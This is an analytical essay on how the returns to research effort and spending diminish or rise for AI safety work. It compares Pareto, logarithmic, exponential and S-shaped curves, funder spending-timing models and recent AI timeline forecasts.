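Cotton-Barratt took the Pareto model from *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013), which applied it to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with general-purpose abilities. Fallenstein and Mennen predicted when researchers would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs, not when AGI itself would arrive, according to *New Paper* (2013), the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They compared this earlier point to an aircraft starting to taxi to the runway some time before take-off.

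They justified the Pareto distribution in three ways. The first was dimensional analysis, an argument from the lack of a natural unit. The second was a link to stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent quantities are added together and, apart from the bell curve, have power-law tails. The third, which is the most useful for comparing returns curves, extends Laplace's rule of succession, a classical formula for the chance that something will happen for the first time after a run of failures.

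Suppose each researcher-year has the same chance λ of solving the problem, but nobody knows λ. For any given λ, the chance that the problem is still unsolved after z researcher-years is e^(−λz). If prior belief about λ is proportional to λ^(α−1) and the first z₀ researcher-years have failed, averaging over λ gives a chance of exactly (z₀/z)^α that the problem is still unsolved after z researcher-years in total. The estimated chance that the next researcher-year succeeds falls even though λ is constant, because each failure makes low values of λ more likely.

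With α = 1, the planner initially treats every value of λ as equally likely. As α shrinks towards zero, the planner comes closer to treating every order of magnitude of λ as equally likely, and η approaches 1. Choosing between a Pareto with α = 1 and logarithmic returns therefore means choosing between these two starting beliefs, and Jeffreys's arguments favour the belief that is flat in the logarithm of λ.

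*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, uses a discrete relative of this model. It assumes that AGI takes an unknown amount of research time, researchers or computing power, and updates on the failure to build it by the end of 2020. Each amount has a beta-geometric distribution, which means that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and belief about that chance follows a beta distribution. The parameter a governs how much weight very low chances get. As the number of failures n grows, the hazard approaches a/n and the curvature approaches 1 + a. Davidson chose the parameters by comparing AGI research with other kinds of research and by common sense, roughly as Cotton-Barratt had proposed for α.

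Both works are about the difficulty of building AI, which affects the deadline. Neither estimates the difficulty of making AI safe, which could have a quite different distribution. Fallenstein and Mennen's practical conclusion is also about the deadline, since MIRI quotes them as saying that a Pareto distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median. For instance, after 60 years without success, a Pareto distribution with α = 1 has its median 60 years ahead but gives a 14% chance of success in the next ten years. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years gives less than a 1% chance. A planner could accept this argument for acting early and still think returns to safety research are logarithmic.

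### Opportunities of known quality

Returns diminish even when a funder knows exactly how good each opportunity is, because the funder takes the best first and the next one is worse. A simple assumption about the supply of opportunities produces a curve with constant η, which economists call *isoelastic*.

Let q be the good that an opportunity does per dollar, and let E be the total amount that the funder could spend on opportunities at least as good as q. Suppose this supply follows a Pareto distribution, so that E is proportional to q^(−a). A funder who starts from the top and has spent E is then buying at a quality proportional to E^(−1/a), so

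η = 1/a

Returns are logarithmic if a = 1, which means that halving the standard doubles the amount of money that meets it. If mediocre opportunities are more plentiful than that, a is above 1 and returns diminish more slowly. In 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, modelled the returns to GiveWell's funding with η = 0.375. This corresponds to a ≈ 2.7, so more than six times as much spending would meet the standard if it were halved.

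The argument has a problem when nobody has spent anything yet. If η is 1 or more, the first dollars do an infinite amount of good, because the area under z^(−η) near zero is infinite. There must therefore be a limit to how good the opportunities can be, just as the box model needs a lowest plausible difficulty. If other funders have already taken every opportunity above a certain standard, the best remaining ones are all about equally good, and η is close to zero at first.

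It also concerns a different question from the one about D. It can describe a portfolio of research grants, where many projects each add something and a funder has some idea of their quality. It is of little use for a single problem that nobody knows how to solve, where the main unknown is the quality of each approach.

Cotton-Barratt studied a case in between, a field of many equally beneficial problems whose difficulties are spread evenly on a log scale. Returns are roughly logarithmic if researchers know the difficulties and take the easiest problem first, but diminish more slowly if they don't know them and work equally on every unsolved problem. In a spreadsheet example with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the value of extra work fell to about a quarter as total work rose from 200 to 1,000 units (a curvature of about 0.86). It fell only by a factor of 1.4 between 1,000 and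 2,000 units (a curvature of about 0.5). With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9 over that second range, close to the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns would give.

The effect arises because each solved problem frees effort for the ones that remain. Cotton-Barratt doubted it would appear in practice, since work in a field usually raises new questions faster than it answers old ones. That doubt seems right for AI safety, where nobody has a fixed list of problems to solve.

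### Risk that falls by a constant fraction

Economists who ask how much to spend on AI risk have tended to skip D and write down a curve for the risk itself. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumed that each unit of spending removes the same fraction of whatever removable risk is left. In the notation used here, with δ₀ for the risk if nobody spends anything and φ for the share of it that spending could remove, the risk after z units is

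δ(z) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−cz)

The first term is the risk that no amount of spending can remove. The benefit of one more unit falls as e^(−cz), so the curvature is η = cz. It starts at zero, reaches 1 when 63% of the removable risk has gone, and keeps growing. As a belief about the problem's difficulty, the curve implies a constant, known hazard rate for finding a solution. This is far from ignorance, since it puts 70% of the probability of a solution within a single power of ten of z.

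Jones's baseline assumes a 1% AI risk that arrives after ten years. Half of the risk is removable, and spending one year's GDP would halve the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, or 1.58 years of GDP in total, which removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves η at about 1.1. Exponential and logarithmic returns therefore happen to diminish at nearly the same rate at the baseline optimum. Across the other scenarios, η at the optimum ranges from about 0.2, when spending is least effective, to about 2, when spending is most effective or when Jones gives some weight to future generations.

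The shape matters more for two other features of the model. First, spending nothing can be the best choice, as it was in 33% of Jones's ten million simulations with randomly drawn parameters. The first dollar removes only a finite amount of risk, so it may not be worth its cost if the risk is low or the work ineffective. With a power-law curve that starts from zero effort, the return on the first dollars is unlimited, so spending nothing is never best. Second, past work lowers the risk but doesn't otherwise affect the returns to new work. Spending another year's GDP halves the remaining removable risk whether the field is new or a century old. Under logarithmic returns, a planner mainly needs to know how much work has already been done.

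Jones assumed the exponential form to make the model solvable. It would be reasonable in some cases, such as a series of independent checks that each catch the same share of the remaining flaws. But it treats the effectiveness of spending as known, while Jones treated it as uncertain in the simulations. Jones drew the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate uniformly from between 0 and 99%, found the best spending for each draw, and averaged the answers. A planner who has to choose before learning that fraction should average the curves first and then find the best spending. The share of removable risk left after spending z years' worth of GDP is then about 1/(1 + z), which behaves like a Pareto with α = 1. After five years' worth, 17% of the removable risk is left, against 3% on the baseline curve. Averaging over uncertainty about effectiveness turns the exponential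 into a power law, as it did in Fallenstein and Mennen's third argument.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also used a constant fraction, but applied it to time. The paper estimates when launching a superintelligent AI would be best for people alive now, some of whom will die of other causes during the wait. In its basic model, safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe at launch by a fixed percentage each year. If that risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years.

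This model does not include effort, so its curvature depends on how fast the field is growing. If the field does the same amount of work every year, risk falls exponentially with effort and η grows without limit, as it does for Jones. If cumulative effort grows by 20% a year, a 10% yearly cut in risk is equivalent to a Pareto curve with α of about 0.58, with η constant at about 1.6. Forecasts of yearly safety progress therefore determine the shape of returns only when combined with a forecast of effort.

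Bostrom then dropped the constant rate because researchers tend to solve the most tractable problems first. He assumed that risk falls by 5% or 10% a year before AGI exists. Once it exists, researchers can study the real system and use its help, so risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months. The rate drops to 25% for the next year, to 5% or 10% for the following five years, and to 2% after that. If the rate in the five-year stage is 5%, risk falls by 48% in the first 1.3 years after AGI arrives, and the remaining risk falls by 23% over the next five. At 2% a year, a further 23% reduction would take almost 13 years.

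The best waiting times in this version cluster at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, when the assumed rate drops. If AGI is available at once and the starting risk is 50%, raising the third-stage rate from 5% to 10% lengthens the best wait from 1.3 years to 4.1 years. Because of the burst of progress, the same researcher-year also achieves more just after AGI arrives than just before. Results therefore depend on when the work is done as well as on cumulative effort, and no single value of η can capture that.

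## The case for thresholds and S-shaped returns

Under the logarithmic rule, an extra researcher-year is worth most when hardly anyone has worked on the problem. This is wrong when we know that a small effort cannot succeed. In that case, the amount that an extra researcher-year adds to the chance of success starts at or near zero, rises as total effort approaches the range where success is possible, and then falls.

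### Floors and ceilings on difficulty

Cotton-Barratt gave a simple case in the 2014 post on unknown difficulty. A project combines a task of radically unknown difficulty with a predictable, repetitive part of difficulty 1,000, so its total difficulty has a *floor* of 1,000. Suppose the unknown part has the log-uniform belief of the earlier worked case, between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. The chance of success is zero up to a total of 1,010, and beyond that

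F(z) = ln((z − 1,000)/10) / ln(10,000)

| Doubling of cumulative effort (researcher-years) | Added chance without the floor | Added chance with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1,000 | 7.5 points | 0 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 7.5 points | 50 points |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 7.5 points | 12 points |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 7.5 points | 9 points |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 7.5 points | 8 points |

The unknown part has an even chance of taking less than 1,000 researcher-years, so half the probability lies within that distance of the floor. Above the floor, the curvature is z/(z − 1,000), which is 2 when the total is 2,000 and 1.1 when it is 11,000. The logarithmic rule can therefore be used again for a field far past the floor.

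Early work is still useful when there is a floor, because the first thousand researcher-years count towards the total at the deadline as much as any others. Cotton-Barratt gave a similar answer to the worry about the next $100 for fusion. The money matters for the difference it makes to the whole course of the work, and a short stretch with no chance of success has little effect on that difference. The floor changes the advice only if the deadline might come before the field reaches the floor, or soon after.

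COVID-19 vaccines required a lot of spending before they could do much good. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Under the logarithmic rule, going from $1 million to $2 million would have been as useful as going from $40 billion to $80 billion. But a vaccine had to reach billions of people, so even in early 2020 people could see that it would need far more than $2 million. Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026), in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, put the cost of development and delivery at $79.4 billion, including $3.70 per person vaccinated for delivery alone. At that price, delivering vaccines to about 540,000 people would have used up the $2 million, leaving nothing to develop or make them.

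We may also know the maximum difficulty of a problem. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a slow, repetitive method is sure to work after 100,000 researcher-years, but a quicker one may exist. Suppose that without the slow method, our belief about the effort required would be log-uniform from 10 to 10 million researcher-years. A third of the probability would then lie above 100,000, and the slow method moves all of it to that point. Each doubling of effort adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success until the last one, from 50,000 to 100,000, which adds 38. The jump comes later if effort spent looking for a shortcut does not advance the slow method.

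Some work has no diminishing returns. One page of proofreading is much like another, as Cotton-Barratt noted, so the work in a 100,000-word book is fairly easy to estimate. If each corrected page has value by itself, every hour is worth the same until the last page, and η is zero. If only the finished book counts, the returns curve is a single step at a known point. Clearing a heap of rubbish from a yard is similar. The number of lorries that fit in the yard at once limits the speed of the work but doesn't change the total amount needed.

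### Fields too small to use more effort

Extra effort may achieve little in a new field even when its problem has no obvious threshold. *A cause can be too neglected* gives examples from animal welfare that almost nobody seems to work on, such as baitfish and the rodents fed to pet snakes. Much of the first money pays for preparation, because newcomers have to build up the knowledge from scratch and then probably start an organisation in which every employee is a beginner.

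*Concave and convex altruism* compares projects with S-shaped returns to a gold deposit deep underground. The first effort goes into digging, the next brings up the gold that is easiest to reach, and after that each ounce takes more work. This pattern undermines the usual advice to give each dollar wherever it does the most good at the margin. A donor following that advice would never start digging, because the first dollar brings up no gold. The essay suggests comparing whole projects instead, by multiplying the value of the best plausible outcome by the chance of reaching it, then dividing by the full cost of the attempt.

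Increasing returns also make gambling sensible. If doubling a budget would more than triple what it achieves, a donor who cares only about expected impact should stake the whole budget on a one-in-three chance of doubling it.

Donors who each have too little money to reach a threshold need to save or coordinate. Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, illustrates this with two donors choosing between two projects. The conventional project achieves 0.6 units of good with one donor and 1 unit with both. The other project aims to change an institution, and achieves nothing with one donor but 2 units with both. If each donor considers only what one contribution can do alone, both will choose the conventional project. Broi adds that when money arrives gradually, it may be better to save it until there is enough to cross the threshold than to spend it on easier projects as it comes in.

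### How much a planner has to know

Defenders of the logarithmic rule can accept all of these cases. The rule is meant for problems whose structure is unknown, and a person who knows something about the structure should use that knowledge instead. Cotton-Barratt presented the floor and the ceiling as cases where we have such knowledge. The disagreement is therefore about how much anybody knows about a particular problem.

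Knowing that a threshold exists does not guarantee increasing expected returns. A law either passes or fails, but Broi points out that campaigners usually don't know how much campaigning would tip the decision, so their expected returns can still diminish. In a later comment, Broi called elections a promising case for increasing expected returns because the number of votes needed is known in advance, and added that the less information people have, the weaker the effect. With the bell-curve beliefs discussed earlier, the range of increasing returns almost disappears for someone who barely passes the test of ignorance.

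A threshold can be definite in units of knowledge but uncertain in units of research effort. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that promises to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and how long AI development is held up. A tight risk limit requires a minimum stock of safety knowledge before the deadline. But nobody knows how productive safety research is, so the effort needed to build that stock is uncertain, and the regulator can guarantee both promises only if it has a lower bound on productivity. Without such a bound, the returns to effort may be smooth even though the knowledge requirement is sharp.

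A planner also has to be fairly sure of a floor before it reverses the advice. Suppose a planner thinks there is probably a floor of 1,000 researcher-years but gives some weight to the ordinary box model. Averaging the two curves, an extra researcher-year is worth more at a total of 2,000 than at a total of 100 only if the planner is more than 90% sure of the floor. Work at a total of 100 is so valuable in the box model that even a 10% chance of that model being right favours the smaller total. Just above the floor, at a total of 1,100, slightly less than even odds of the floor are enough to favour the larger total. It is easy to justify 90% confidence for a vaccine that must reach billions of people, but much harder for an open research question, where a short proof or a simple idea might be enough.

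The other reply is that early work may pay by drawing in later work. Suppose a field always ends up k times as large as its early total, z. An extra early researcher-year then adds k researcher-years to the final total. If returns are logarithmic at that final total, each of these is worth 1/(kz ln(y/x)), and together they are worth

k × 1/(kz ln(y/x)) = 1/(z ln(y/x))

This is the ordinary logarithmic value of a researcher-year at a total of z, even if z units alone could never have solved the problem. The result holds only if the final total is far above any floor and later effort depends on earlier effort. The second condition failed for the COVID vaccine, because other people were clearly going to spend far more than $2 million whatever the first million achieved. That condition is more plausible for an obscure field whose first results lead others to join.

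### A spending model with an S-shaped curve

Cook and Corlouer (2022) built S-shaped returns into a timing model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In their model, a single funder controls all the money that one community of donors has set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on safety research and how much on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence combine into a quantity called preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well is a logistic (S-shaped) function of preparedness when AGI arrives. The funder wants to maximise this chance, averaged over the possible arrival dates.

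Without influence and some other features, the model reduces to three equations:

M′(t) = rM(t) − x(t)

R′(t) = x(t)^0.3

U = ∫ p(t) / (1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))) dt

In the first equation, money M grows at the interest rate r and shrinks with annual spending x. In the second, annual spending adds to the stock of research R. The third gives the overall chance of success, U, where p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t. R₀ is the amount of research that gives an even chance of success, and l sets the steepness of the curve.

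In the second equation, returns diminish with each year's spending, for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. Doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much research that year, and doubling the research takes ten times the money. Spending $10 million a year for ten years therefore produces five times as much research as spending $100 million in one year. This penalises late rushes, as Kamien and Schwartz's separation of money from effort did.

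The third equation gives S-shaped returns. The marginal chance of success from one more unit of research is lQ(1 − Q), where Q is the chance of success so far. While Q is small, each extra unit multiplies Q by nearly the same factor. The marginal chance is largest when Q is 50%, so returns increase until Q reaches 50% and diminish after that.

This curve assumes a good deal of knowledge about how difficult the problem is. In the medium-difficulty version of the model, the chance of success is 10% at the 2022 level of preparedness and reaches 90% after another 44 units. If the field already had 5 units in 2022, 80% of the probability lies within a single power of ten, compared with the 30% that Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance allows. Cook and Corlouer's figures for past spending imply that the field had more than 5. This degree of confidence follows from the values they chose for the starting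 chance and the steepness, and they don't argue for it.

The full model has about 40 inputs. Cook estimated them and reported spending at least five minutes on each, and sometimes only five. They include the exponent of 0.3, which has a 90% range from 0.1 to 0.6. Other inputs are an initial fund of $4 billion, growth of 20% a year falling to 8.5%, and a loss of 3% of the research stock each year as it goes out of date.

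### Spending rates and the size of the fund

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three levels of difficulty and three median dates for AGI. The table gives the best average share of the fund to spend per year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI came in 2022 | Extra preparedness needed for even odds | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 5 units | 25% | 18% | 15% |
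| Medium | 10% | 22 units | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 64 units | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The last row gives ranges because the essay gives different figures in different places: 8% and 6% for a 2040 median, and 5%, 6.5% and 9% for 2050. The effect of difficulty still clearly depends on the date. A harder problem calls for faster spending with a 2030 median, but slower spending with a later one.

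The S-shape could explain this pattern. When the problem is hard, the field starts on the flat part of the curve, where extra research adds little. If there are decades left, the funder can let the money grow and then use it to reach the steep part. If AGI is likely by 2030, the money has little time to grow, and any left unspent at the deadline is worth nothing in the model. Cook and Corlouer did not run the same cases with logarithmic returns, so their results do not show how much of the pattern comes from the S-shape rather than the other assumptions.

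The benefit of a better spending schedule also depends on the problem's difficulty and the deadline. Compared with spending 4% of the fund every year, the best schedule found improves the result by 39% for a medium problem with a 2030 median, by 12% for a hard problem with the same median, and by less than 2% for a hard problem with a 2050 median. Even a large error in the spending rate may therefore make little difference when the problem is hard and the deadline is distant.

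A rich funder spends quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, while a poor one saves to reach it later. Cook and Corlouer attribute this difference mainly to the S-shape. They also report the utility, U, for different starting funds. In the full model, U is the chance of success, with later successes discounted by 2% a year.

| Starting fund | Utility | Average gain per extra $1 billion since the previous row |
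|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 0.031 | – |
| $40 million | 0.044 | 0.36 |
| $400 million | 0.092 | 0.13 |
| $4 billion | 0.317 | 0.06 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 | 0.01 |

The last column falls at each step, so over this range an extra dollar is worth less to a richer funder, even though success is S-shaped in preparedness. This is probably because the exponents on annual spending make the first dollars spent in any year the most productive. The value of an extra dollar falls more slowly than it would under logarithmic returns, since each tenfold increase in the fund adds more utility than the one before. An S-shaped link between research and success can therefore change the best spending schedule without giving increasing returns to money.

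More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after the essay appeared. Halving the fund lowers utility from 0.317 to 0.219 and shifts the model's optimal strategy towards saving. An earlier expected date for AGI would shift it towards spending.

### Betting on a late deadline

A funder who thinks AGI will probably come soon may still do best to save in case it comes late, but Cook and Corlouer found that this is only occasionally true. The chance of success must be low now but rise steeply at a level of preparedness that the funder can reach within a few decades. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much.

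Their example has a median AGI date of 2030, a discount rate of 0.5%, and research that can largely replace influence. The chance of success if AGI arrived immediately is 0.1%, and l is 0.1. One more unit of preparedness then adds 0.01 percentage points to that chance. At the middle of the curve, 69 units further on, one more unit adds 2.5 points, which is 250 times as much. A late deadline can therefore dominate the calculation even if it is a hundred times less likely than an early one. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit would be worth less at the larger total.

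The size of this advantage depends on the assumption that the present chance of success is 0.1%. If it is 10%, as in the medium case, one more unit of work adds 0.9 percentage points now and 2.5 at the middle of the curve, less than three times as much. Saving for a late deadline is then worthwhile only if such a deadline is fairly likely. If the present chance is so low that no affordable amount of work would reach the steep part of the curve this century, saving to reach it would fail, and the best plan in the model is to spend at a steadier rate.

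Sometimes the best strategy in the model is the opposite bet, spending fast in case AGI comes early even though the median date is 2050. This happens when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. This result depends on the changing price of influence, so an S-shaped curve alone would not produce it.

### How far the results can guide spending

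The best spending rates are much lower when the inputs are uncertain. In a later simulation that drew nearly all of them at random, the best fixed rate was 4–6% of the fund per year, and the best simple two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are well below the 35% in the most urgent case, but still higher than the community's actual spending, which Cook and Corlouer estimated was at most 3%. Part of the drop may be because averaging over S-curves with different midpoints gives a flatter curve, although many other inputs varied too.

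The simulation used few samples. It also allowed for a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is imminent, after which the funder can quickly spend some of the remaining money. Cook later called the handling of this feature "subtly problematic", because the value of spending before the alarm relative to spending after it can depend on the unit used to count money. Cook credited Phil Trammell with the point and had not computed corrected results. The table of nine cases assumes no alarm, so it avoids this problem.

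S-shaped returns also make the best schedule harder to find. Saving for later and spending quickly now can each be better than all similar schedules, so a computer search may settle on the worse of the two. Cook and Corlouer warned that their method does not always find the overall best schedule, so some of the spending rates they reported could be wrong even if every input is right.

They also kept the returns to annual spending fixed over time, although they thought a shortage of good projects and of people to vet them was holding funders back. Grantmakers can ease that shortage by funding new groups early. Large budgets would then be more productive later, which supports spending modestly on building the field early and saving much of the rest.

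Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness, especially if AGI is far off, was that it doesn't properly account for research funded by others. The omission hardly matters if there is little such research. If there is a great deal, the funder's own schedule has little effect. For amounts in between, the S-shape makes the direction of the error hard to predict, because outside research could bring the field to the steep part of the curve just as the funder's savings become available, or carry it past that part before the funder has spent them.

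## How the choice of curve moves effort earlier or later

A donor who supplies a small part of a field's effort can take everyone else's work as given. Let p(T) be the probability that the deadline falls in year T, and let z(T) be the cumulative effort that the field will have reached by then. A unit of work done in year t is in time for every deadline after t, and for each of those it adds the marginal chance at the total reached. Seen from today, its value is

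V(t) = Σ p(T) f(z(T)), summed over every T later than t

Moving the unit to a later year removes deadlines from this sum and adds none, so waiting is better only if something else improves in the meantime, such as the relevance of the work or the amount of money available. The loss from waiting depends on how much the removed deadlines contributed to the sum, which in turn depends on the returns curve.

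### The discount on late deadlines

Suppose that the marginal chance is proportional to z^(−η) and that cumulative effort grows at a steady rate g, so that z(T) = z(0)e^(gT). Then

f(z(T)) ∝ e^(−ηgT)

A planner should therefore discount late deadlines at a rate of ηg a year, on top of any difference in their probability. Under logarithmic returns η is 1, so the discount rate is g, the growth rate of cumulative research effort. If that is 20% a year, a deadline 20 years away gets 1.8% as much weight as an equally likely deadline today. If returns don't diminish, η is 0 and there is no such discount.

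When growth is uneven, the discount rate in any year is η times that year's growth rate of cumulative effort. If a field receives the same amount of work every year, its cumulative effort grows by about 10% in the tenth year and 2.5% in the fortieth, so the discount rate falls over time.

If a deadline that hasn't yet arrived has the same chance, δ, of arriving each year, V(t) falls at a rate of δ + ηg, and a donor should hold on to money only if it earns more than that. With δ at 3% and g at 20%, the required return is 13% a year if η = ½, 23% if η = 1 and 43% if η = 2. An ordinary investment return of 7% justifies waiting only if η is below 0.2.

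Nearsightedness makes no difference to this rule, as long as the relevance of work depends only on how long before the deadline someone does it. With a constant yearly risk, the expected time to the deadline stays the same, so next year's work will be no better aimed than this year's. Nearsightedness is a reason to wait only when the planner expects the time remaining to shrink, for example because the deadline will probably fall around a particular date.

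### Two possible deadlines

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a deadline in 5 years and an 80% chance of one in 20 years. Cumulative effort is 1 today and grows at 20% a year, so it will be 2.7 at the early deadline and 55 at the late one. Work postponed until just after the fifth year adds nothing if the deadline comes early. The last two rows of the table use a log-normal distribution for difficulty, with its median at the 20-year total of 55.

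| Returns curve | Value lost by postponing | How much more productive the postponed work must be to break even |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0 | 20% | 1.25 times |
| η = 0.5 | 53% | 2.1 times |
| η = 1 (logarithmic) | 83% | 6 times |
| η = 2 | 99% | 102 times |
| Log-normal, σ = 3 | 75% | 4 times |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.7 | under 0.1% | hardly at all |

Every row uses the same probabilities and growth rate, but the loss from delay ranges from almost nothing to almost everything. The wide log-normal belief leads to nearly the same allocation as the logarithmic rule, while the narrow one leads to the opposite, because someone who knows that the problem needs about 55 units also knows that 2.7 will not be enough. The early deadline gets exactly its 20% share when the standard deviation is a factor of about 3.4, and should get more when the difficulty is less certain than that.

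A narrow belief can also favour working early. If its median were at the 5-year total instead, postponing would lose nearly all the value, because the field would almost certainly have solved the problem long before a late deadline.

Nearsightedness matters here because the late deadline will be closer once the early one has passed. If today's work is fully relevant to the early deadline but only a tenth as relevant as later work to the late one, working now is better when η is above 0.43, and five times better under logarithmic returns. But if today's work is only a tenth as relevant to the early deadline too, working now is better only when η is above 1.2. Ord's 2014 guess that early research might have less than a tenth of the value of later research is therefore compatible with either answer, depending on whether the research would still be useful if the deadline came soon.

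### Work that enlarges the field

Some work makes the whole field larger by a lasting percentage, for instance by training people who go on to train others. If it raises cumulative effort by a small share ε at every later date, it adds εz(T) units by a deadline at T, and each of those is worth f(z(T)). Its value is

ε Σ p(T) z(T) f(z(T)) ∝ Σ p(T) z(T)^(1−η)

Under logarithmic returns the exponent is zero, so the benefit of a given percentage increase in research effort doesn't depend on the size of the field. Making the field 1% larger adds the same chance of success whether the deadline comes after 5 years or after 20, so each deadline counts in proportion to its probability. In the earlier example, where difficulty lies between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, the added chance is about 0.11 percentage points for any total effort within that range.

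This is true only if η = 1. When returns diminish more slowly (η < 1), a lasting percentage increase is worth more at a late deadline, because it adds more units by then and each has lost little value. When returns diminish faster (η > 1), the increase is worth more at an early deadline. In the two-deadline example, the early deadline accounts for 5% of the value of field-building if η = 0.5, 20% if η = 1 and 83% if η = 2.

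When η is not constant, enlarging the field by 1% helps most for deadlines at which its total effort will be close to the most likely difficulties, because z × f(z) is the density of difficulty on a log scale. The early deadline accounts for 13% of the value of field-building under the wide log-normal belief in the table above, and almost none under the narrow one.

### Cotton-Barratt's comparison of soon and later

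Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report compared two versions of the AI safety problem. In the first, S, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years. In the second, L, it arrives in the five decades after that. The 20-year dividing line was a guess about where the best strategies would start to differ, and moving it does not change the structure of the model.

The first model assumes that extra work has no effect on how much work other people do. Let p be the probability of each version, n the relevance of work done today, and r the total relevant effort the problem will have received by its deadline. Under logarithmic returns, a unit of work on S is worth

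p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

times as much as a unit of work on L. The second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that all growth comes from past work. Anyone who raises the effort done so far, h, by 1% then raises it by 1% for ever. Since the value of a lasting percentage doesn't depend on the deadline under logarithmic returns, the comparison reduces to

p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people estimated the first ratio after a discussion. The other ratios each received five estimates, made without discussion.

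| Ratio | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Effort so far, later to soon | 1 to 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the soon problem is about three times as valuable for its direct effect. The second gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable for the growth it causes. The first model's result ranges from 0.12 with all the lowest answers to 153 with all the highest.

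The two models deliberately err in opposite directions, and Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between them. The report concludes that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, and that people working on the later problem should choose their work largely for the attention and further effort it attracts. It also concludes that the field was perhaps neglecting the soon problem, partly because someone who spends twenty years preparing for an unlikely early deadline will probably look foolish afterwards, even if the choice was right.

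The full version of the model includes a term for how widely beliefs about each problem's difficulty are spread, but Cotton-Barratt dropped it because it changes little. If one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and the other's spans three, the term is only 2. The model also requires the expected value of 1/r, which can be far from 1 divided by the expected value of r. If r, the later total, is equally likely to be 10 or 100, its average is 55, but the average of 1/r is 0.055, about three times as large as 1/55. Uncertainty about how fast the field will grow therefore raises the value of work on the later problem.

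### The same models with other curves and newer forecasts

Varying the curvature η of the returns curve shows how much these results depend on the logarithmic assumption, as Cotton-Barratt warned they might. In the first model, the tenfold ratio of total effort enters as 10^η instead of 10. In the second, the result is multiplied by 10^(η−1), which is 1 only under logarithmic returns (η = 1).

The probabilities also need updating. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year, in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, meaning a system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50%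 by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Interpolating linearly between the first two dates gives about 41% by 2046, so the ratio of soon to later is now about 0.7. The table shows how many times as valuable work on the soon problem is as work on the later one, with the other medians unchanged.

| Model and probability ratio | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct value, 0.22 (2015) | 1.0 | 3.3 | 33 |
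| Growth, 0.22 (2015) | 0.21 | 0.66 | 6.6 |
| Direct value, 0.7 (2026) | 3.3 | 10.5 | 105 |
| Growth, 0.7 (2026) | 0.66 | 2.1 | 21 |

With the 2015 ratio, both models favour the later problem if η is below 0.48 and the soon problem if η is above 1.18. They disagree between those values. For someone who passes Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance, any constant curvature must be between roughly 0.85 and 1.15, which is within the range where the models disagree. Their choice between soon and later therefore depended on how much early work draws in later work, and a more precise estimate of η would not have settled it.

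With the 2026 ratio, both models favour the soon problem as long as η is above 0.68. The change in the forecasts has therefore made the conclusion less sensitive to the curvature, but it is still sensitive to knowledge of the difficulty. If belief about the difficulty is log-normal with σ = 0.7 and a median equal to the total effort the later problem will receive, the first model makes work on the later problem about 21 times as valuable as work on the soon one, even with the new ratio.

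These figures combine new probabilities with old guesses about effort and relevance, and the same researchers might well guess differently today. The new probability is also uncertain. Ord's median of 2038 is for a different milestone, AI that can seize control of the world. If the later half of his forecast is roughly log-normal, the ratio is about 2.6, which favours the soon problem in both models at all three curvatures.

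Other forecasters put very little probability outside the first 20 years. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) separately forecast when AI will be good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. Kokotajlo's 80% range ended in 2030, Halstead's in 2050 and Lifland's in 2070. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

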